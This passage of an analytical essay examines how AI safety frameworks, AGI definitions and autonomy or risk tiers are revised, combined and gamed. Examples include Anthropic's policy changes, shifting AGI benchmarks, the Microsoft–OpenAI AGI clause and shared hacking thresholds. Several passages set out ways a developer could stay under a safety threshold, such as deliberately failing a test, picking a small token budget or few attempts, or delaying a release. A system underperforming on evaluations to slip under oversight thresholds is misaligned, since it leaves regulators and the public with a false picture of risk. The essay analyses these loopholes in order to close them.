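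The defence also covers only the changes that Anthropic was candid about. In its announcement, Anthropic discussed the unilateral commitments at length but did not mention the list that contained cyber operations, or the commitments on security audits, whose nearest equivalent is now in the compliance framework. Someone who accepts everything Williams and Freund say about the pause can still object to the 27 silent changes.

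### Telling learning from weakening

A company may revise a threshold because it has learned something or because it wants an easier rule, and the new wording may be the same in both cases. Zhu's method can't distinguish these reasons because it compares texts. The circumstances of a revision are better evidence of why the company made it.

The timing of a change is useful evidence of motive, because a company has less to gain from relaxing a rule long before it affects any model than just before a release. Anthropic revised its highest safety levels before it had a model that needed them, which counts in its favour. Its narrowing of the security standard in May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, looks worse. Anthropic explained that it thought weapons risk came mainly from large numbers of users getting round a model's safeguards, so the few employees able to steal a model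 made little difference. That argument is reasonable, but it applied equally well six months earlier, so it does not explain the timing.

A revision that follows a missed requirement is harder to judge. In 2024, after missing a testing deadline by three days, Anthropic extended its testing interval from three months to six. It cited the quality of the tests as its reason, which an outsider could check by seeing whether later rounds used better methods.

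The direction of changes across several revisions also helps show whether a company is correcting honest mistakes. A company doing so should sometimes find that its old rules were too lax. In version 3.0, Anthropic weakened, removed or relocated 56 commitments and strengthened 4. A split this lopsided would almost never happen if mistakes in either direction were equally likely and the changes were independent. But many of the 56 follow from one decision about unilateral commitments, and the first policies may have been too strict because companies knew so little when they wrote them. Google DeepMind's version 3.1 made 10 changes that strengthened its framework and 6 that weakened it, which is closer to what ordinary correction would produce.

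A revision may also improve a framework in some ways and weaken it in others. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, thought that version 2 reasoned more clearly about tests and safeguards than the beta and dealt far better with the risk of misaligned models inside the company. He also thought the new version wasn't much of a commitment, because it didn't specify how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked.

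Anthropic's rules for its Roadmap say it will try not to make a goal less ambitious "simply because we are unable to achieve" it. Applying the same test to version 3.0 as a whole is awkward, since one of Anthropic's reasons for the rewrite was that it might be unable to meet the higher requirements. Anthropic would point to the word "simply", since its argument about competitors was another reason.

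That argument can be tested later. In version 3.0, Anthropic promises that if every competitor with a highly capable model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, it will match or exceed their safeguards and delay its own models until it does. If competitors improve and Anthropic follows, the collective action problem was probably a real reason for the rewrite. But the policy lets Anthropic decide whether the evidence about competitors is strong enough, and if it decides the evidence isn't, outsiders will again have to judge how it used that discretion.

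## How definitions of AGI levels shift

Zhu found changes in safety frameworks by comparing the wording of successive versions, but the meaning of an AGI level can change while its wording stays the same. Morris and colleagues rate a general system "Competent" if it reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks. This definition doesn't specify which tasks count, who the skilled adults are or how to combine the results, and changing any of these choices changes what "Competent" means.

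### One system, two verdicts

Suppose testers compare a system with skilled adults on seven tasks, and two organisations each pick five of them for a test.

| Task | Skilled adults it outperforms | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coding** | 85% | Yes | Yes |
| **Translation** | 80% | Yes | No |
| **Medical exam questions** | 75% | Yes | No |
| **Essay writing** | 70% | Yes | Yes |
| **Planning a long project** | 40% | Yes | Yes |
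| **Learning an unfamiliar game** | 35% | No | Yes |
| **Remembering last week's instructions** | 10% | No | Yes |

The system rates as Competent on test A, where it beats the median on four of the five tasks, but only as Emerging on test B, where it does so on two of five. Both tests are reasonable. Morris and colleagues want a benchmark to include learning new skills, which favours test B, but they don't specify which tasks to use.

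The rule for combining tasks matters just as much. The system beats the median on four of the seven tasks, or 57%. Morris and colleagues write that passing "the majority" of a benchmark is enough for practical purposes, which would make the system Competent. In the same paragraph they predict that the required share will be "a very high percentage", which would make the system Emerging. They also leave open whether some tasks should be compulsory. If learning new skills were compulsory, the system would fail because of the unfamiliar game.

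Other researchers have chosen stricter or more definite rules. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes scoring a system in each area, such as reasoning or memory, by its worst result on any set of tests in that area. If the seven tasks were the tests for one area, the system would score 10%, although its average is 56%. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage published a list of ten tasks and said that completing eight would be strong evidence of generality.

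Changing the human comparison group can move a system even further. Suppose 5% of adults can program, and a system outperforms 30% of those programmers. It falls short of Competent when compared with programmers. Compared with all adults, it outperforms the 95% who can't program and 30% of the rest, or 96.5%, which is enough for Expert. Morris and colleagues rule out the comparison with all adults because they count only people who have the relevant skill. But they don't specify how much skill a person needs, and the median professional programmer is much better than the median person who has finished an online programming course.

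The comparison group can also change without anyone choosing a new one. Morris and colleagues leave open whether the people in it may use tools, including AI tools. If they can use AI assistants, the median programmer improves as the assistants do, and a system rated Competent in 2023 could be rated Emerging in 2026 without getting any worse at programming. That may be the more useful comparison for an employer, but it means the standard for "Competent" changes over time.

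Morris and colleagues have renamed Level 4 from "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional" but kept its threshold at the 99th percentile. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, use the older name, which does little harm because they also give the percentile. They object to the other axis, which classes a system as either narrow or general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that they instead propose five degrees of generality, based on the breadth of tasks an agent has mastered.

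### Six criteria for judging a definition

In June 2026, J. E. Aguilera Briones, a researcher in Mexico, proposed a procedure for deciding whether a definition of AGI is good enough to settle public claims. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* scores definitions as low, partial or high on five criteria and adds an unscored audit of who controls the definition. Its results for the Levels of AGI are as follows.

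| Criterion | Question | Score | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Operationalizability** | Is there a test whose result competent people would accept? | Partial | The paper describes a future benchmark but doesn't supply one |
| **Generality** | Does the definition require breadth that a claimant can't adjust afterwards? | High | Generality is one of the scale's main axes |
| **Autonomy** | Is it clear whether a system must act independently? | High | A separate scale grades autonomy |
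| **Reference standard** | Whom or what must the system match? | Partial | The human percentiles need further specification |
| **Stability** | Will the same rule mean the same thing later? | Partial | New versions are public, but revision has no set procedure |
| **Governance** | Who writes, certifies and revises it, and who gains? | Not scored | Benchmark choice, certification and revision remain linked to Google DeepMind |

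On stability, Aguilera Briones concludes that revision remains "discretionary at a decision-relevant point". This means Google DeepMind could settle any of the open choices after seeing how its own models perform. Aguilera Briones doesn't accuse the company of doing so, and says that its control of the scale isn't evidence that it rated today's systems strategically.

None of the five kinds of definition in the study scored high on stability. To score high, a definition needs a threshold fixed in advance, numbered revisions that apply only to later results, and old results that people can still interpret. ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle benchmarks that test how efficiently a system learns, came close, but its second version shows that even a well-run revision can cause drift. Its makers announced and justified the new version, but it was so much harder than the first that scores on the two aren't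 comparable.

Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, wrote the criteria and did all the scoring, and acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether other people would reach the same scores. The generality score for Morris and colleagues' definition looks generous, and "Partial" seems a better fit. To score high on generality through a range of domains, a definition must fix that range before anyone sees a system's results. Morris and colleagues require breadth but leave the tasks open, which is why tests A and B could disagree.

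### Google DeepMind's 2026 framework

In March 2026 Google DeepMind published a second framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. Three of its authors had also worked on the levels. It is meant to fill in what the levels left open, and it differs from them on all three points.

- **Tasks.** Testers measure ten cognitive faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Ideally the test questions are private, and an independent party audits both the questions and the results.
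- **People.** The comparison group is a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, instead of people who have a particular skill. They do the same tasks as the AI system, with the same instructions and tools.
- **Combination.** Each system gets a profile of ten scores. The framework distinguishes a system that is below the human median on at least one faculty from a system that is above it on all ten.

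The new framework describes the old levels as a first step and leaves them in place, but it gives no rule for converting a profile into a level. It has no "Competent" tier. Even a system at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties would need further scrutiny before anyone drew conclusions.

The 2023 rule and the 2026 framework can easily disagree. A system above the median on nine faculties but at the 45th percentile on memory has "significant cognitive weaknesses" under the 2026 framework, but could well be Competent under the 2023 rule because that rule requires meeting the threshold on only most tasks. Using the 2026 tests to award a 2023 level would change the tasks, the comparison group and the rule for combining scores at once.

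Requiring all ten faculties also makes measurement error matter more. Suppose a system is slightly better than the median person on every faculty, but each test has a 15% chance of wrongly placing it below the median. If the errors are independent, the system has a 20% chance of passing all ten tests (0.85^10) but a 99% chance of passing at least six. The framework asks testers to report their uncertainty, which would help readers tell a real weakness from a measurement error.

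Testers still have some discretion in how they combine many task results into one score per faculty, because the framework allows anything from simple aggregation to a statistical model. It also recommends testing the whole system, including built-in tools, because that is what people use. It acknowledges that a model can then seem more intelligent because of the software around it.

### When AGI was a term in a contract

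For several years, valuable rights depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* reports that reaching AGI would have ended the companies' exclusivity deal. Aguilera Briones infers from public reports and later disclosures that, under the terms in force from 2019, OpenAI itself initially decided whether it had reached AGI. This arrangement let OpenAI classify itself even though it stood to gain from crossing the threshold and Microsoft stood to lose.

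Under an October 2025 agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI, OpenAI would still declare when it had reached AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology would still continue until AGI. The full contract wasn't public, so outsiders couldn't check how demanding the panel's test would be.

Willison (2026) quotes a joint statement of 27 February 2026, in which Microsoft and OpenAI said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged. On 27 April they announced new terms. Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI keeps paying Microsoft 20% of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Under the old terms, an early verdict of AGI could have saved OpenAI a great deal of money.

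Directions on Microsoft (2026), an analysis firm, concluded that payments no longer depend on AGI, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reported that the clause was gone. In September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that the term AGI no longer had a contractual trigger attached and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (quoted in Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Aguilera Briones notes that the public documents give no reason for the change and don't show whether the expert panel still has any role.

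The companies changed who certified AGI and then what followed from it, while saying as late as February that the definition was the same. A date and a payment cap are much easier to apply than a disputed word. But the companies could make this change because both were parties to the contract, whereas a country that had written someone else's definition of AGI into its law would have no say in changes to that definition.

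### Claims that AGI has arrived

Brockman made those remarks on 3 September 2026, at the launch of GPT-6 Astra, and ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Horne (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the company was not officially calling Astra AGI.

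Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived. Kanchwala notes in *'AGI Has Arrived'* that Huang's post also mentioned the Nvidia hardware used to train Astra. Nvidia profits from enthusiasm about AI, which is a reason to ask for Huang's evidence but doesn't make him wrong. The AGI Society found that neither he nor Brockman had specified a definition, a test or a threshold.

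*'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) connects OpenAI's claim to its charter's definition of AGI, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." The launch results don't settle whether Astra meets it. *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (roughly, "When has AGI really arrived?"; 吴, 2026) points to Astra's scores of 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test that resembles office work, and 59.3% on a test of complex professional tasks. Astra often failed at such work, but a score of 59% doesn't show whether it outperforms people at 59% of jobs.

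Astra did far better on ARC-AGI-3, where a system must work out the goal and rules of unfamiliar environments without instructions. It scored 62.7% with the organisers' standard software and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests. It also used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. If customers get a similar set-up, the higher score is the better guide to what they can do with Astra. That score also fits Google DeepMind's whole-system approach better. The organisers warn that a near-perfect score isn't proof of AGI.

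Verdicts about AGI also depend on which system gets credit for a result. Within days of the claims, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The AGI Society points out that a more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra formalised and verified it. Crediting Astra with the proof would mean judging it on the combined abilities of two systems.

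Some people think AGI arrived years earlier. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google tells Musser that "we got AGI when we started to have language", because language models could do an open-ended range of things. Morris and colleagues place that definition at Emerging, their Level 1, and OpenAI's charter definition at Exceptional, their Level 4. Two people who agree that AGI is here can therefore be using definitions three levels apart. AI researcher Joscha Bach tells Musser that a truly intelligent system should need far less data and computing power, which their scale doesn't measure.

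The paper that defines the scale doesn't include a rating for Astra. Its 2025 revision renamed Level 4 but kept the ratings from September 2023, when no public system had reached Competent AGI.

### Moved goalposts or better tests?

People may change a definition after machines have met it because they dislike the result. Musser writes that AI researchers used to redraw the line between people and machines after every advance, such as victories at chess and Go, to keep the two apart, and that AI companies are now trying to erase it. Both groups can have reasons other than accuracy. Aguilera Briones observes that an economic definition lets a company present AGI as distant when it wants less regulation, and as close when it wants to raise money.

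The other explanation is that the early tests measured the wrong thing. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could only play chess, so people who had thought that chess required general intelligence were wrong. Morris and colleagues similarly argue that the Turing Test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, often shows how easy people are to fool. People can replace such tests and still recognize what the machines achieved. Morris and colleagues, for example, rate Deep Blue as an Exceptional narrow system.

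The chess example favours the second explanation, because anyone could see what Deep Blue was missing. It is harder to judge a critic who rejects a result without naming an acceptable test. Marcus proposed five tasks for AGI in 2022. His later list with Brundage kept four of them, dropped cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen and added six others. When he answered Huang, he cited an existing list with a pass mark, so readers could check Astra against it, although lengthening the list could look like moving the goalposts.

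Google DeepMind published its ten faculties six months before Astra's launch and illustrated them only with imaginary systems, so it is hard to argue that it designed them to deny a competitor's success. Its choice of test questions is more open to suspicion. It was still developing tests with academics in March, and if it chooses questions after September, it will already have seen where Astra is weak.

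## Designing tiers that leave less room for choice

Much of the gaming described so far works because one label combines several properties. An agent's autonomy level, for example, can reflect what the agent is able to do, what its operator lets it do and how much harm it could cause. A developer can change the label by changing whichever property is easiest to change. The obvious remedy is to rate each property on its own scale.

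### Separating capability from permission

In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe how their employer, the oil company ExxonMobil, grades its AI agents. They start from the way companies treat staff, where an engineer may be able to do a job alone but still need a manager's signature.

The framework has two scales. Capability runs from C1, a model or tool that returns a result when someone calls it, to C5, a system that could run an entire operation. Permission runs from A1 to A5. At A2 the agent only gives advice, at A3 it acts under supervision, and at A4 people set its goals and limits but don't approve each step. Reviewers rate capability first, and the result caps the permission, so a C3 system can get A3 at most. They then use the company's risk questionnaire to decide how much of that permission to grant. If the risk is unacceptable even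 at A1, the team has to redesign the system.

One of the company's systems finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. Reviewers rated it C4 but allowed it only A3, because a badly run repair job could corrupt other data. Another system helps engineers who go through about 20,000 field reports a year. It is rated C3 and runs at A2, because nobody can undo a wrong choice of part once the part is down a well.

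Under Feng and colleagues' single scale, a developer can turn an L5 agent into an L4 agent by adding an approval prompt. With separate scales for permission and capability, the prompt might lower permission from A5 to A4, but capability would stay at C5. Anyone reading the record would see a very capable agent restricted by a prompt, and could ask whether the prompt works.

The sensor system also shows why reviewers should rate a whole system instead of its parts. Each of its component agents is C3, but together they can find a gap, work out the cause and start a repair, which makes the system C4. The ARC framework gives a group of agents the highest risk tier of any member, and a rule like this would miss an ability that only the whole group has.

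The permission rating still depends on judgement. Zheng and colleagues justified A3 for the sensor system partly by calling its repairs reversible, but they decided against A4 because a repair could cause silent errors in other data. Both statements may be true, since an engineer can reverse an error only after noticing it. Another reviewer could have given more weight to either one. The company has not yet published data on how consistently its reviewers assign levels.

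The cap also gives teams a new reason to overstate an agent's capability, because an agent has to be rated C4 to run at A4. If a regulator required expensive safeguards at higher capability ratings, teams would also have a reason to understate capability.

### Profiles with several scores

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel go further in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. They score each system from 0 to 5 on autonomy, generality, goal complexity (how many subgoals it can balance and put in order) and efficacy (how much it can change in the world).

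| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AlphaGo** | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| **ChatGPT-3.5** | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools** | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| **Waymo car** | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, has the same autonomy score as Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools. A law based on autonomy alone would treat them alike, although AlphaGo can only move stones on a simulated board and Claude can operate a computer.

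The efficacy score depends on how much a system can change its environment and whether that environment is simulated, mediated (a person has to carry out what the system suggests) or physical. A system with limited powers in a physical environment scores 3, the same as one with intermediate powers in a mediated environment. These scores leave room for argument too. AlphaGo has complete mastery of its simulated game, which could earn it a 3, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give it a 1 because it can't change the rules.

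A profile describes a system as deployed, so it changes when a developer adds tools or memory. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel therefore suggest reassessing agents for each deployment. This makes it harder to get a low rating for a bare model and then sell it with powerful tools, but it requires much more assessment work. They leave open how much an agent can change before it needs a new profile.

A profile of four scores lets vendors advertise whichever one flatters them. The seller of an agent with Claude's profile could print "Level 4" in large type and mention in the small print that this refers to goal complexity. A single scale doesn't prevent misleading advertising either, as the marketing of Tesla's Full Self-Driving showed, and a profile at least gives buyers and competitors something to check the advertisement against. Regulators could also require a company that quotes one score to print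 all four, in a fixed order and at the same size. Legal duties can be tied to a specific score regardless of which one the seller advertises. For example, a law could require an emergency stop for any system with an efficacy of 4 or more.

The objection is stronger for buyers. The drivers Seppelt and colleagues surveyed struggled with one definition at a time, and would probably find four scores harder. Lawmakers have a similar problem, because four scales with six levels each allow 1,296 profiles, and nobody will write a rule for every one. Someone eventually has to turn the profile back into a single tier.

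### Average, maximum or minimum

Suppose an agent scores 5, 2, 2 and 1 on four scales. The average is 2.5, the maximum is 5 and the minimum is 1. The table shows what happens if the developer manipulates the scores.

| What the developer does | Scores | Average | Maximum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | 5, 2, 2, 1 | 2.5 | 5 | 1 |
| **Argues a 2 down to 1** | 5, 1, 2, 1 | 2.25 | 5 | 1 |
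| **Argues a 2 up to 5** | 5, 5, 2, 1 | 3.25 | 5 | 1 |
| **Adds a fifth scale on which the agent scores 1** | 5, 2, 2, 1, 1 | 2.2 | 5 | 1 |

Changing any score changes the average, so a developer can shift it by working on whichever score is easiest to dispute. Lowering the maximum requires bringing down the 5, which is probably the score that worried the regulator, and increasing the minimum requires raising the 1, the weakness that an advertisement would leave out.

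A developer can easily raise a tier set by an agent's highest score or lower one set by its lowest score. Inflating one score to 5 is enough to raise the maximum for an agent with four 1s, and failing one test on purpose is enough to lower the minimum to 1 for an agent with four 5s. The maximum therefore suits tiers that bring burdens, which developers want to avoid, and the minimum suits tiers that bring prestige or sales.

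The ARC framework of Liu and colleagues scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions and assigns its risk tier by its highest score, so a single 3 puts it in the highest tier. In one of their examples, a decision-support system averages only 1.42 but is high-risk because it handles regulated data and scores 3 for data sensitivity. The framework also calculates an average to separate low from medium risk, but as written the average never changes the tier, because an agent with any 2 is already medium-risk and an agent with only 1s always averages 1.

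Setting an agent's tier by its highest score on any dimension tends to fill the top tier. If an agent had a 10% chance of scoring 3 on each of twelve independent dimensions, it would have a 72% chance (1 − 0.9^12) of at least one 3. In the illustrations by Liu and colleagues, four of the seven kinds of agent are rated high-risk and none is low-risk. They anticipate the complaint that this is too restrictive, and cite voice technology that Britain's National Health Service adopted and benefited from despite its high-risk features. They reply that no number of low risks should offset a high one, and that early warnings help developers build lasting products. These are good reasons to look at such systems closely, but they don't show that all of them need the same controls. A tier that holds most systems also doesn't help a regulator decide which to examine first.

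Under this rule, a single score can also change an agent's tier. Liu and colleagues rate an agent that makes purchases and payments as medium-risk, with a 1 for "action authority". Their rubric gives a 1 to systems that only read or advise and a 3 to those with full authority to execute transactions. Changing the agent's score to 3 would move it to the top tier. The scores are illustrative, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that scoring is subjective, but a developer who wanted the lower tier could argue for a lower score on action authority.

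The best example of a minimum is in the AAI scale, which Chojecki (2025) proposes in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*. It grades systems from 0 to 1 on ten axes, such as planning, memory and tool use, and sets minimum scores for each level. "Full AGI", for instance, requires at least 0.9 for planning and 0.85 for memory, along with evidence that the system can improve itself. The scale also has an overall index, a weighted geometric mean. Because this index multiplies the scores, a zero on any axis makes it zero, but a score that is merely low reduces it much less. With equal weights, a system with 0.9 on nine axes and 0.1 for memory gets an index of 0.72. The separate minimum for memory keeps that system out of the upper levels.

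Chojecki's later paper, *The Geometry of Benchmarks*, counts only a system's worst result in each area and requires the system to pass the threshold in every area to reach a level. Extra tests can't raise the score, so a company gains nothing by running tests until one goes well, as it could under most rules. But this gives power to whoever picks the tests, since a rival could keep a system out of a level by adding a test that it fails. And if the top level ever carried legal duties, a developer could avoid them by leaving its system weak in one area, such as memory.

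A regulator could use both rules on the same profile, so that the agent with scores of 5, 2, 2 and 1 would have the duties of a 5, but its seller could advertise it only as a 1. A company could no longer gain by describing its product one way to regulators and another way to customers. But honest companies whose products score unevenly would have heavy duties and no simple way to advertise what those products do well.

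### Thresholds based on expected harm

Even a good rule for combining scores needs thresholds that keep their meaning. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose minimum thresholds, or floors, that all frontier AI companies would share, though each could adopt stricter ones. For deliberate misuse they start from expected harm:

expected harm per year = number of attempts × probability of success × harm per success

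For example, they assume 50,000 ransomware attacks a year on large companies without AI. If half succeed and each success costs $4 million, the harm is $100 billion. They then assume that a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would add 5,000 attempts, of which 60% would succeed, causing another $12 billion in harm. Across ten kinds of attack, the added harm comes to $67.9 billion a year if anyone can use the model.

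These values are illustrative. Anterola and colleagues chose the inputs themselves, and set the inputs for the ten kinds of attack so that the harm without AI would total $500 billion. That total comes from an outside estimate with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion.

The formula gives companies a common unit. OpenAI's thresholds for hacking describe what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's threshold describes the resulting harm, so outsiders can't easily compare them. The formula also makes the rating depend on who gets access.

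| Who can use the model | Added harm per year (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| **Anyone can download it** | $135.8 billion |
| **Anyone can use it online** | $67.9 billion |
| **Anyone, with safety filters** | $39.3 billion |
| **Vetted customers only** | $0.32 billion |
| **The company's own staff** | Under $0.01 billion |

Anterola and colleagues compare these figures with $1 billion, which they take from California's law on frontier AI. Only the last two rows are below it, which would give companies a strong reason to call their access "vetted". The $0.32 billion figure depends on guesses about how well vetting works, and would pass $1 billion if vetting let through slightly more than three times as much harm as they assume. They therefore treat vetting as a target for auditors to check, using evidence such as how often false identities get through.

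However, the dollar figure isn't much use for telling models apart. About 73% of it comes from phishing, common malware and other unsophisticated crime. By the same calculation, a model that couldn't complete a full attack on a company's network would still add about $50 billion, far above the $1 billion threshold.

### A fixed test for hacking

For this reason, Anterola and colleagues base their proposed floor for hacking on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, rather than on the dollar figures. A model crosses the lowest threshold if it completes the whole attack at least some of the time, with a budget of 100 million tokens and the same supporting software as every other model. Higher thresholds would cover finding new security flaws and breaking into well-defended targets.

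No model released before 2026 had completed the attack. Claude Opus 4.6 failed all ten attempts in February. In April, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in six. OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as High capability and added safeguards, but Anthropic's policy had no hacking threshold that Mythos Preview's stronger result could trigger. Under a shared floor, both models would have needed extra safeguards.

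Fixing the token budget matters because models do better with more tokens, with no sign of levelling off up to 100 million. A company that could choose its own budget could choose a small one to keep its model below the threshold. But attackers can use more than 100 million tokens, which may make a model dangerous even if it stays below the threshold in testing.

The number of attempts matters just as much. Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero, so that one lucky run doesn't settle the result. But with the type of interval they use, a single success in ten attempts puts the lower end at about 0.3%, so one run can still settle it. A short series can also miss a model that succeeds only rarely. They require testers to fix the number of attempts in advance but set no minimum, so a company could choose a low number.

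### Why biology has no floor yet

Hacking is common enough to leave records of attacks, break-ins and losses, so researchers can correct a bad estimate. Anterola and colleagues find that none of the three terms in the formula can be observed for sophisticated biological attacks. There have been effectively no attempts in modern times, nobody has seen a full attack succeed, and the casualties are hypothetical. Experts can give careful estimates but have no data to check them against.

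The probability of success is also harder to break down. It is the product of the chances of success at several stages, from planning to delivery. If an attacker would already succeed at planning 80% of the time, a chatbot that helps with planning can multiply the overall probability by at most 1.25, because the chance at that stage can't exceed 100%. Help at a stage with a 1% chance of success could raise the overall probability far more. Most tests measure the early stages, which depend on information, and the strongest models have already reached the top scores on some of these tests. The later stages depend more on physical work and hands-on skill, and there are few good tests for them.

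Anthropic's trials of how much its models help people come closest to testing the whole process. Claude Opus 4 multiplied participants' scores by 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just under Anthropic's preset threshold of 2. Anthropic judged the next model, Opus 4.6, to be slightly less helpful. The trials were small and Anthropic gave no confidence intervals, so the differences may be noise. Outsiders can't repeat the trials.

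Anterola and colleagues therefore say that a floor would need estimates from a range of experts for each difficult stage, with the uncertainty carried through to the result, but they don't set one. A company under pressure to publish a number could have filled the formula with guesses, and the result would have looked as reliable as the one for hacking.

### A speed limit for AI research

Anterola and colleagues can't trace a particular path to harm from AI that accelerates AI research, so they measure the speed of AI progress. A company crosses their threshold if a model makes AI progress at least five times as fast as the earlier trend for at least three months.

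They derived this from the companies' own thresholds. OpenAI's threshold is progress at five times the 2024 pace for "several months", which they take to mean three. That would bring 15 months of normal progress, 12 more than usual. Anthropic's is twice the normal pace for a year, which would bring 24 months of progress, also 12 more than usual.

The test compares two of a company's models released at least three months apart, dividing the gain in a capability index by the time between releases. Claude Mythos Preview scored 161 on Anthropic's version of the index, 16 points more than a model released 134 days earlier, which is a rate of 43.6 points a year. The earlier trend, based on two older Claude models, was 16.4 points a year. Progress was about 2.7 times as fast as before, well short of 5 times.

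The earlier trend has to come from a fixed period, or the baseline could rise along with the pace. Google DeepMind's wording, "historical rates", allows this.

The two thresholds are equivalent only at the values used in the calculation. A company that ran at 4.9 times the normal pace for a year would get almost 47 months of extra progress, nearly four times the amount at either threshold, without ever crossing the shared threshold. Mythos Preview's pace of 2.7 times normal, kept up for a year, would pass Anthropic's threshold but not the shared one. Setting the threshold directly at 12 months of extra progress in any year would close this gap.

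Companies could also manipulate the release dates. Suppose a new model scores 25 points more than one released 100 days earlier, a rate of improvement 5.6 times the old trend. If the company holds the new model back for another 20 days, the rate falls to 4.6 times the trend and the model no longer crosses the threshold. Anterola and colleagues recognise this problem and would prefer to use the date training finished, but outsiders may need an audit to learn that date.

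### Capability or intent

Some thresholds depend on what a system is rather than how high it scores. SAE's driving levels depend on what the manufacturer designed the system to do, while other definitions depend on what the system can do. Each type can miss cases that the other covers: a threshold based on intent misses a car that can drive itself but that its maker calls driver assistance, and one based on capability misses an unreliable robotaxi prototype.

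A definition that applies if *either* condition is met covers both cars. Like taking the maximum of two scores, it includes too much, and it could even cover the lane-keeping system of a carmaker with long-term plans for a robotaxi. The wording also has to keep the two conditions independent. California's new definition includes the words "capable of" and "designed to", but refers back to SAE's levels, which depend on intent. For general-purpose AI, the capability condition has to be tested, so a developer could still influence the result by putting little effort into the tests.

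By contrast, a seller should be able to advertise a system as autonomous only if the system can operate alone and the seller intends customers to use it that way.

### Steps or slopes

Gradual obligations reduce what a developer can gain from a small change in a score, as the notch model showed. A framework can approximate them by splitting one large step into several. With the model's numbers, a single step of $10 million gives developers less than 5 points above it a reason to lower their scores. With four steps of $2.5 million each, only developers less than 2.5 points above a step would have that reason. There would be four such ranges, so more developers would have a reason to lower their scores, but each would escape only a quarter of the obligations.

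People can agree on whether a system has crossed a sharp threshold, which is an advantage the model leaves out. Anterola and colleagues chose "more than zero" for their lowest hacking threshold partly because it is harder to dispute than a number such as 5%. Obligations that increase gradually need precise measurements. Two successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate from about 3% to 56%, so an obligation that rose with the success rate could be very light or very heavy depending on luck. Training compute is easier to measure, and obligations that rose gradually with it would remove most of the reward for trimming a training run to just below 10^25 operations.

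Some duties can't increase gradually. A company can audit 10% of its agents' actions or 50%, but it either releases a model or doesn't. It is probably best to combine gradual duties with a sharp threshold, so that monitoring and reporting increase in small steps well before the point where a release can be stopped. China's subdivision of Level 2 and the EU's trouble with plus signs on energy labels suggest that these steps need official definitions and plain names.

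### The case for abandoning levels

Some critics would get rid of levels altogether. In *Unsafe At Any Level*, Canellas and Haga argue that a Level 2 driver is like someone whose teammate alone has the instructions and may stop without notice. The driver must then finish the job at once and take the blame if it fails. Engineers automate what they can and leave the rest to a person, although research since the 1950s has shown that people can't watch a machine attentively for long.

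They think the levels encourage this by describing only the machine. Thomas Sheridan, who helped invent such levels in 1978, wrote forty years later that he never meant them as a recipe for design. He gave the categories for cars as an example of levels that don't suit their context.

The Defense Science Board, a group of outside advisers, gave the US military similar advice in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012). In slides presenting its recommendations, the board told the Defense Department to "abandon efforts to define levels of autonomy" and develop a reference framework instead. ClearanceJobs' *Unmanned systems missions uncoordinated hindered by design* (2012) lists the framework's three facets as cognitive echelon, mission timelines and human-machine system trade spaces. Roughly, designers would consider whose decisions the machine supports, how the work shifts between people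 and machines during a mission, and the trade-offs of each way of dividing it. Bornstein's Defense Department briefing, *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (2015), still cited the three facets.

This advice makes sense for engineers, who can work with a long description. A drone might fly to an area without help but need constant attention once it gets there, and a single level for the whole mission would hide the difference. A regulator, however, has to decide whether a particular product needs a permit, and writing down which descriptions need one creates a threshold again.

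Canellas and Haga point to a way to hold companies responsible without tiers. Under US law, a designer can be liable for an accident if it left out a precaution and scientists already knew that leaving it out was systematically linked to such accidents. A company can't escape this liability by choosing a lower level. But courts act after someone has been hurt, and their decisions take years. That may be tolerable for car crashes, which are frequent and limited in scale, but it would be a poor way to deal with the thousands of deaths that OpenAI's thresholds are meant to prevent.

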